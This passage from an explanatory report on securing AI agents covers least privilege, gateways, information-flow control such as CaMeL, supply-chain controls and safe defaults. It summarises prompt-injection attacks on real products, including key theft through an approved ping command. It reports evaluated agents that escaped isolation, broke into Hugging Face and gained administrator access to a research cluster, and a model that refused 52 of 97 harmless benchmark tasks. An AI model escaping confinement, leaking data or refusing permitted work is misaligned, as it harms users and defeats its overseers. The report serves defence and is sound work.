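Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege and complete mediation, are also basic principles for agents, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey. Information-flow control adds a third kind of limit. Different parts of the software enforce them:

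- *Least privilege* is the job of the login and credential system. When a customer signs in, the system issues a token that opens only that customer's records and expires after the conversation. The database refuses all other requests. The model never supplies the customer number, so no message can change it.
- *A check on every action*, or complete mediation, is the job of a gateway between the model and its tools. Security engineers call this a reference monitor. Before each refund, the gateway checks who owns the order, what it cost and how much the shop has already refunded. It has to record the payment in the same step, or two simultaneous messages could each collect $100.
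- *Information-flow control* is the job of the program that runs the agent's plan. This program labels data with its origin, carries the labels along as the data moves, and refuses any tool call that would send data where its labels forbid.

The first two limits can't catch every leak. Suppose another of the shop's agents is allowed to read sales figures and email suppliers. A malicious instruction could make it put the figures in a plausible email to a supplier, a problem that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises about sandboxes that permit email. Both actions are permitted, and only information-flow control takes into account that the email's contents came from the sales figures.

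A gateway also gives little protection if there is a way around it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an incident in OpenAI's internal evaluations. The agents being evaluated could not reach the internet directly, but a shared service for downloading software packages would make requests for them. The agents used this service to communicate between runs that should have been isolated. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

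Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the incident shows incomplete mediation. They disagree with some critics' conclusion that a capable enough agent will escape any confinement, though they concede that proper confinement is difficult to build. The refund agent's builder should look for indirect routes to a payment, such as a finance system that automatically pays any invoice the agent can create.

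### Eleven attacks on real products

Christodorescu and colleagues compared eleven published attacks with five security principles. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, they used these three:

- *Tamper resistance*: attackers can't alter the trusted computing base, which is everything that security depends on, such as the gateway and its rules.
- *Secure information flow*: sensitive data doesn't reach untrusted places, even by an indirect route.
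- *Human weak link*: the design allows for people who misread a permission request, set a rule too loosely or write a bug.

All eleven attacks broke secure information flow. The last column shows which other principles the paper's summary marks:

| Target | What the attack did | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private emails in a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
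| Devin, a coding agent | Made its whole file system public | Least privilege |
| Devin, in a second attack | Sent passwords and other secrets to a stranger's server | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | Planted a memory that leaked every later conversation | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | Changed the agent's settings so that it would run any command | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the user's browser and stole the login token | Complete mediation |
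| Command-line AI tools | Printed hidden codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied the user's personal details onto an attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor | Leaked secrets after reading a malicious support ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leaked keys through an approved network command | Least privilege |
| A computer-use agent | Pasted a web page's command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

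The longer case descriptions also identify failures of least privilege in ChatGPT's memory, and of complete mediation and tamper resistance in Cursor. The sample can't show how common each failure is, because Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, published ten of the eleven attacks. Secure information flow is also so broad that nearly any harmful prompt injection would violate it.

Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which tests a network connection. An attacker could make the agent ping an address that contained stolen keys, and looking up the address sent the keys out. The allowlists at Flowise and Upsonic failed in the same way, through the arguments to an approved command. The Amp attack shows why the refund limit has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

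### Fixing the plan before reading the message

The gateway limits what each action can do. A builder can also prevent untrusted text from choosing the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for this. The simplest is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. The shop could use it to send customers a link to their last order, but not to assess a complaint.

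Plan-then-execute is more flexible. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss first commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends producing the whole plan before any outside data arrives and leaving it unchanged afterwards. A malicious calendar entry can then alter the text of the email, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient.

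The refund agent can't use this pattern in its basic form, because the customer who makes the request may also be the attacker. The plan therefore has to come from the shop. It also needs a second pattern, the dual LLM, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The shop's cases are similar enough that a programmer can write the plan once, with no need for a privileged model:

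1. The login system supplies the customer number.
2. A quarantined model reads the message and returns one of this customer's orders and one of four reasons: damaged, missing, late or other.
3. Ordinary code fetches the order and calculates the refund from the price.
4. If the claim meets the shop's rules, the code asks the gateway to pay. Otherwise it passes the case to staff.
5. A quarantined model drafts a reply, and the code sends it to the address on the account.

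A malicious message can make step 2 return the wrong order or reason, and it can corrupt the reply in step 5, but it can't add a refund or control who gets the money.

### Tracking where each value came from

Programmers can't write a plan in advance for every request that a general assistant receives. For these cases, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed CaMeL in 2025, in which a model writes the plan as a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

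1. The privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
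5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

One example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if its recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. In the shop, the price and card number would carry the order database's tag. If a malicious message made the quarantined model return "$500" as the amount, that value would carry the message's tag and the interpreter would refuse the payment.

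The tags are necessary even with two models. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan without tags in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends it. Tags prevent that leak, but they can miss leaks through the choice of message. If a plan sends one message when a secret is true and a different one when it is false, the recipient learns the secret although neither message contains it.

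*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports leaks of this kind in CaMeL's own tracking. CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it under a secret condition. If the condition leaves the variable unchanged, that also reveals something, but the variable stays marked as public. CaMeL also restarts a program after an error, and its tracking doesn't cover the code that does this. Each attempt that a policy blocks can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so an attacker who can force many attempts could eventually recover the whole secret.

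A later system, CaMeLoT, extends CaMeL by checking the entire plan before any tool runs, so it can reject a plan that would break a rule at its last step and show the model which sequence of steps was at fault. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical screen. In this version, the privileged model has to write all the plan's loops and branches before anything reads the screen.

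### When one agent instructs another

Suppose the shop splits its agent in two. The support agent handles the conversation and sends the payments agent a request that includes a summary of the customer's message. Even if CaMeL protects both agents, the payments agent treats everything the support agent sends as a trusted request, including any malicious instruction that remains in the summary.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that a planted instruction can change an agent's plan even when every agent in the system runs CaMeL. They asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the third received the summary as part of its instructions and added the email to its plan.

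The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. In the shop, the instruction would be a fixed sentence such as "refund the order in the attached variable", and the order number would travel separately.

### Completed tasks and successful attacks

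Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured what these protections cost. They divided the assistants in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks, into teams of agents. Each model attempted 97 harmless tasks, followed by 949 runs with planted attacks, in each of three configurations:

| Model | Tasks done, no CaMeL | Tasks done, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks done, multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks succeeded, multi-CaMeL |
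|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL eliminated a serious weakness but also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than two-thirds. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so the test shows only the drop in task completion, about 21 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed against GPT-5.5. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends more on its guarantee about the plan than on any measured reduction in successful attacks.

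The low task scores for Fable 5 are partly due to the benchmark. The model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Stronger models generally lose less, but in a second benchmark, on industrial equipment, Fable 5's success rate fell from 88.4% to 67.9% with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5's fell from 87.5% to 79.5%.

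Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can add a step, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its plan. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than defences based on filters or prompts, because it has to generate long programs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies on data, so their figures cover only the protection of the plan. Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also tested Randori, their own agent, whose information-flow tracking comes with a computer-checked proof:

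| System and model | Harmless tasks done | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The 48 runs are three attempts at each of 16 tasks, so small differences mean little, and some of the CaMeL attack runs did not finish. Still, the policies cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed nearly in half. Garby and colleagues cite another system, TypeGuard, that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

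Randori avoids most of this loss through endorsement, a statement in the plan that the program may trust a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose. The model must write these exceptions before it sees any outside data, and a reviewer can find them in the code. Without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 of the 48 runs instead of 31. The shop's plan makes a similar exception by letting the customer's stated reason influence a payment.

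In the attack results, the plan alone protected against 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. But a plan can be too general to give this protection. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, a model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which let the file's author choose among them.

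Restrictions make the refund agent less useful, but by less than they would a general assistant, because most of its cases follow a few patterns. Staff have to handle the rest. If 300 claims a day exceed the $100 limit and each takes four minutes, staff spend 20 hours a day on them. Raising the limit to $200 would shorten the queue but double the largest possible loss from one message.

### Policies that are hard to write

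The shop can state its refund policy in numbers because its agent has only four actions. A general assistant may visit any website and combine tools in ways nobody listed in advance, and its owner's rules may be as vague as "do not share sensitive data". Christodorescu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to translate such rules into enforceable policies. A second model could write the policy or judge each action, but an attacker might deceive that model too.

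CaMeLoT partly automates the writing of security rules. A model drafts formal rules from plain English, and ordinary code rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. These checks don't catch a well-formed rule that misstates what the owner wanted.

Because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, a cautious system gives the output every label that the input had. This causes no trouble when a reply to a customer draws on their message and their order, because the customer may see both. But if an assistant summarises 50 documents with different restrictions, all 50 restrictions apply to the summary, and there may be nobody allowed to read it.

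Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific applications. A narrow agent's policy is also easier to maintain. Staff can read each rule, and if the shop lowers the refund limit to $50, everything the old policy prohibited remains prohibited.

### Wrong answers that break no rule

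Even when all the controls work, a customer can get money without a prompt injection by falsely claiming that a lamp arrived broken. The quarantined model returns "damaged", the gateway confirms the order and the price, and the shop pays $60 to the right card.

In both successful attacks on Randori, the task was to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The user had told the agent to trust the file, so information-flow control could not stop the attack without also blocking the task. CaMeL's developers had already encountered this case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop.

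Unintentional errors can also get through. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones. The requesting agent continued with its plan as though it had received the data it asked for. In the shop, the model might confuse two similar orders and select the wrong one.

Ordinary business controls help with these cases. The shop can ask the customer to confirm the order before it pays, hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it, and ask for photographs in a random sample of damage claims. A false claim that passes all of these controls can still cost the shop up to $100.

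## Removing whole classes of flaws during development

The refund agent's limits protect the shop only if the software that enforces them works correctly. Suppose the gateway looks up the owner of an order by pasting the order number into a SQL query. A customer could use SQL injection to make the database return their own name as the owner of somebody else's order, and the gateway would then approve the refund. Parameterising the query fixes this bug. But if the shop's software contains 300 queries, others may have the same bug, and a developer in a hurry can add another.

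To remove the whole class, the team sends every query through one function that accepts only a fixed command and a separate list of values. It also sets up the build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished product, to reject code that reaches the database any other way. If a developer forgets about SQL injection and writes an unsafe query, the build stops with an error message. A few exceptions remain. For example, a placeholder can't stand for a column name, so a page that lets customers choose how to sort their orders needs a fixed list of columns. With five exceptions to check instead of 300 queries, reviewers can check each one much more carefully.

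### Languages that prevent memory errors

The malformed file that took over the PDF library exploited a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. C and C++ rely on the programmer to prevent such errors. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and the running program checks the rest. If an image is too long for the memory set aside for it, the program stops, so the office assistant may fail to open the file, but the attacker doesn't gain control of the assistant.

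Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), with 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts it below 20% for 2025. The falling count is better evidence than the falling share, because the share would also drop if people found more flaws of other kinds.

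Vander Stoep, who works at Google, also compares the languages directly. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few for a reliable rate, but even if five more remain undiscovered, the rate would be 1.2 per million, still about 800 times lower. The comparison favours Rust in one respect, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code.

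The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before release. It was in code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the overflow anyway, because it puts protected pages around large blocks of memory.

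Rust did not slow Google's developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These are Google's own figures, and teams may have chosen Rust for code that suited it. However, many of the same developers wrote code in both languages.

### Libraries that leave out the unsafe option

A library can remove a class of flaws by not offering the dangerous operation. For example, a program can start another program by passing the operating system a single line of text. If that line includes a malicious file name, the name can add a second command. If the library instead accepts only a program name and a list of arguments, the operating system doesn't interpret the file name as a command. A permitted program can still do harm, as with npx in the MCP case.

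Developers can also remove code that people don't need to reach before logging in. Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects, including OpenSSH, which many companies use to log in to their servers. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that, without logging in, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of OpenSSH code for an experimental signature method, even though the method was switched off by default. OpenSSH's developers corrected this in version 10.6. The change protects users from every flaw in those lines that depends on access before login, including undiscovered ones.

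### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification for every permitted input. The specification states exactly what the program must or must not do. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote it.

This used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) and РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describe the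 method:

1. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes.
2. It turned each test into a specification, which required that no input of up to 64 MB would make the program fail.
3. It wrote a proof about the compiled program, the instructions that a processor with the RISC-V design would carry out.
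4. A proof checker called Rocq verified the result.
5. Where Claude found a bug, it corrected the library and proved the corrected version.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library, and run to about 180 million lines. Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A 64 MB file has more than 500 million bits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible files of that size.

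That bug also shows why the bounds matter, because a similar one that needed a 65 MB file would be outside the proof. So would a bug in a function that no fuzz test calls. The proofs cover single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running in a simulated Linux environment, so they leave out errors that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads a library as it runs, or when real hardware misbehaves. They are also proofs about RISC-V instructions, and don't automatically hold for the same library compiled for the other processor designs that most servers and phones use.

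A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its answers are right. The gateway could approve a refund to the wrong customer without any memory error. Specifications can cover correct behaviour too, but they take more work. Google DeepMind proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches a specification of its cryptography. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, this took 5.3 million lines of proof about the instructions alone, and people reviewed the 1% of the code that an agent had flagged.

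People still have to write or check the specification, and as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. The software a proof relies on can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof, because the proof didn't cover the runtime. Buyers of a "formally verified" product should therefore ask which property was proved, within what input limits, and which parts the proof assumes are correct.

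### How secure AI-written code is

Developers increasingly leave choices that affect security to coding models. Veracode, which sells code scanning, has tested how often these models choose safely. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes Veracode's first report, which tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks and found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, up from 55% the year before, although nearly all the code compiled.

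The 56% average pass rate combines very different results. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of all tasks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) also gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general ones. These can't combine to make 56%, so the headline figure probably covers a different set of models. The tests used raw models with no instructions about security and no agent to run and correct the code, and few professional teams now work this way.

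*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, tested complete coding agents. The researchers removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had agents rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, which made 450 tasks in seven languages. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

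Five of the six agents produced working code in about 90% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often produced code that was both working and secure, in 25.1% of tasks, while the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max, which had helped to write the tests, ranked in the middle.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases and took every task from a place where human developers had already made the mistake. By design, the original human code would have failed all the security tests. Scores are much higher on easier tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the Sonnet 5.5 model produced working and secure code in 86.7% of sessions on 48 tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a best result of 23.8%,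 closer to Wu and colleagues' finding, on an older benchmark of 105 C and C++ tasks that were also built from real vulnerabilities.

Results for each type of flaw are more useful to a project than the totals. Across all six agents, the combined success rate was 34.3% for memory safety, where the right check is usually close to the code being written. It was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address it should refuse, and 0.7% for exposure of private information. An agent can't tell from a feature description which addresses are forbidden or which customer details are private unless somebody has written that down.

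### Making safe code the easiest code to write

One benchmark task was to import data in YAML, a common text format. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines of Java, ran 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it had called the YAML library's default loader, which lets the file's contents determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed. If the project had offered only a wrapper around the safe loader, with a build rule against calling the library directly, Kimi-K3's first version would not have compiled.

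The cheapest measure is a standing instruction. Wu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with one added sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

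One sentence produced a large gain for three of the models, though more than half of the tasks still failed. Sonnet 5.5 gained much less in the other study. A security instruction raised the share of secure code from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share of working code fell from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the share that was both secure and working rose by only 1.2 points, or about three of 240 sessions.

The evidence for other project settings is mostly indirect:

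| Setting | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Use a memory-safe language for new code | Android's figures, although they don't separate AI-written code from human code |
| Wrap risky libraries and make the build reject direct calls | The YAML task, where the choice of loader decided the result; nobody in these studies tested the rule itself |
| Write down who may see each kind of data and which addresses the server may contact | Agents almost never supplied these rules themselves, even with the reminder |
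| Replace unsafe code that an agent might imitate | Agents did no better, and often worse, when filling gaps in existing code than when building a larger part from scratch |
| Have a second model review the code | At least one of the six agents succeeded on 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best one |
| Run security tests in the build | Agents' own tests mostly checked whether the code worked |

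The 44.0% is an upper limit for combining the six agents, because a team would need some way to recognise which version was secure. Even without a direct test, the build rule has an advantage over the standing instruction because it applies to whatever the model writes, much as the gateway applies to whatever the refund agent requests. It also applies to code written by people.

### Models, data, packages and tools from outside

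A product also contains things that nobody on the team wrote. The office assistant's builder might download a model, train it further on purchased data, install 40 packages and connect an MCP server. Four controls help to establish where these came from:

| Control | What it establishes | What it fails to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Harm that was present before signing, or a stolen key |
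| Pinned version | Every build uses the same version, with the same fingerprint | A flaw or hidden attack in the version the team chose |
| Inventory of components | Which products contain a given model, dataset or package | Pasted code, and anything the list's author left out |
| Approved registry | Components come only from a store the company controls | Whatever the reviewers missed when they admitted a component |

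A signature protects a model file in transit and storage. The model's developer calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Before loading the model, the builder's software recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. They won't match if someone has swapped the file, but they will still match if someone tampered with the model during training. Some model formats can also run code when loaded, so the loading defaults matter even for a signed file.

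Pinning would have protected a project from Shai-Hulud, the npm worm, as long as its pinned versions predated the infection. But a pin also keeps out security fixes until somebody changes it. Many teams wait a few days before accepting new releases so that others can discover a malicious one first, but an attacker can use those days to exploit a flaw that a genuine release fixes. It makes sense to delay routine updates but to review and install security fixes at once.

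An inventory saves time when a flaw becomes public, because the team can look up which products it affects. Public registries give weak assurance, since most of the MCP marketplaces that OX Security tried published its test server. A company's own registry is better only if someone examines what goes into it and the build machines can't download from anywhere else.

For training data, the inventory should record the source of each batch, who could edit it and which models used it. Harmful data can pass screening, and when it does, the builder can use these records to identify the affected models and retrain them without the bad batch.

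None of the four controls reveals which model a hosted service is running. The provider could send a request to a cheaper model, and the answer might look much the same. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but generating the reply with its proof takes about 72 times as much processing per chip as ordinary use. The system might therefore suit occasional audits, but most customers will have to rely on the provider's contract and their own repeated tests.

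### Finding flaws before release

Memory-safe languages and proofs against crashes leave logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. In the shop, such a rule might be that the refunds for an order never exceed the price paid. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI models to find these bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects:

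| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when given the rule as well |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model argues step by step that the code is correct and looks for gaps | 8 | 21 |
| The model directs a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| The model directs a tool that calculates which inputs reach each line | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Writing down the rules nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found. The development team is best placed to write them, because it knows what the program is supposed to do. The gain may be smaller in practice, since the researchers supplied exactly the rule that each bug broke, while a team has to guess which rules matter.

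Memory also helped the newer models. Opus 5 and later models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, but only five of the nine that no model recognised. Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, found one of the 21 and none of those nine, so the improvement holds even after excluding bugs that models might have remembered.

The same search is more useful before release, when one team changes one copy of the code and no attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. After release, the flaw joins a backlog like Project Glasswing's, which has thousands of unfixed findings, and then every user has to install the fix. The team can also judge how serious a finding is more easily than an outsider can. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a flaw that Mythos Preview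 rated critical even though an attacker would already have needed a privileged credential, a requirement that is hard to see from source code.

Developers still need to search for bugs after release because the models keep improving. Code in which Sonnet 4.5 found nothing may contain several bugs that Mythos 5.2 can find, and attackers will soon have similar models. A sensible routine is to search before each release and again whenever a clearly better model appears. But searching helps remove only the bugs it finds, so it supplements languages and libraries that rule out whole classes of bugs.

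### What to do about old code

Android's experience suggests that companies can greatly reduce memory-safety flaws without rewriting all their existing software. Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, an undated page, reports that more than 70% of Android's platform code is in memory-unsafe languages, and few companies could afford to rewrite that much. Android's memory-safety flaws nevertheless fell by more than three-quarters while Google concentrated on new code, probably because years of use and repair have already removed many flaws from old code, while new code brings fresh ones.

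This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because AI models are good at finding flaws that those years of use missed. The proofs for the 123 libraries exposed an exploitable overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Old code that handles files from untrusted sources therefore deserves priority. Google's Chromium team has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, which is a far smaller job than rewriting a browser. The office assistant's builder could likewise start with the PDF library.

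A rewrite can introduce new mistakes, so teams need to test the old and new versions against each other. Proofs about the new code may also be incomplete. Runtime Verification, for example, rewrote a piece of Linux's C code in Rust and proved that the new version did not contain the counting error behind CVE-2024-53104, but had not finished proving that the code never stops unexpectedly on valid input.

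When a rewrite costs too much, a team can prove properties of the existing compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Another option is to change the hardware. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes processors that attach limits to every memory address a program uses and block access outside them. Existing C and C++ programs need only small changes to run on these processors, but the operator needs new chips, and the one described was a prototype. Code that a company can neither replace nor verify should run in a sandbox with few permissions, so that a flaw exposes as little as possible.

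## Choosing the settings a product is delivered with

A sandbox or a login protects a buyer only if it is on when the product arrives or somebody turns it on later, and most people leave their settings alone. *Do users change their settings* (2011), by UIE, a firm that studies how people use software, reports that ordinary users rarely changed anything in repeated versions of one experiment. Programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of a program's options. The people who choose a product's defaults are therefore poor judges of how many customers will change them.

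Many home routers keep the settings they were delivered with. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, a survey of 392 people, estimates that 91% of their routers run with default settings. In Bitdefender's *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?*, a survey of 3,242 broadband users, 47% had never changed the default settings and 84% had never updated the router. Bitdefender also found that 81% kept the default administrator password, while the smaller survey found that people often change default passwords. Even so, a maker that gives every device the same password, which some laws now forbid, can expect many buyers to keep it.

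People change defaults that get in their way, so a safe default lasts only if they can get their work done with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before running most commands. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Nine settings for an AI product

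| Setting | Unsafe default | Safe default | Cost of the safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | Accepts connections from any network | Accepts connections only from the same machine | Remote users need a tunnel or private network |
| Login | None, or one password for all copies | A separate credential created during installation | An extra step, and a way to recover lost credentials |
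| File access | Everything the user can open | One project folder, with its settings files read-only | Work across several folders needs approval |
| Running commands | Any command, with all the user's rights | Commands run in a sandbox | Some builds and tests fail |
| Outside connections | Any address | None, or a short approved list | Package downloads and web lookups stop until someone allows them |
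| Stored memory | Keeps whatever the model reads | Keeps only what the user confirms, with an expiry date | Users repeat themselves more often |
| New tools | Active as soon as anyone adds them | Off until a named person approves them | Useful tools arrive later |
| Logging | No record of actions | A record on the buyer's own systems, without the text of prompts | Storage, and less detail for investigators |
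| Automatic updates | Off | On for security fixes, with a way to postpone | An update can break something |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes with several of these settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs have no network access by default and can write only to the current project and temporary folders. Within the project, the folders that hold settings for Git and for Codex itself stay read-only, which matters because those files can contain commands that a tool later runs. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so an attacker has less chance of getting new text to the model.

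Some settings protect a buyer only when the vendor combines them, such as limits on an agent's network access and on its file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any keys it can read, and that one with unrestricted file access can escape its sandbox and regain network access.

Logging is the hardest default in the table to choose. Codex exports no logs unless configured to, which keeps a developer's work private but leaves the employer without a central record. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. So if logging is optional, investigators will often lack the records they need. The safe default in the table is a compromise that records which file the agent deleted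 but not the conversation that led to the deletion.

### How PyTorch stopped running code from model files

PyTorch is a software library for training and running AI models. Until 2025, its function for opening a saved model, torch.load, by default ran any code the file contained.

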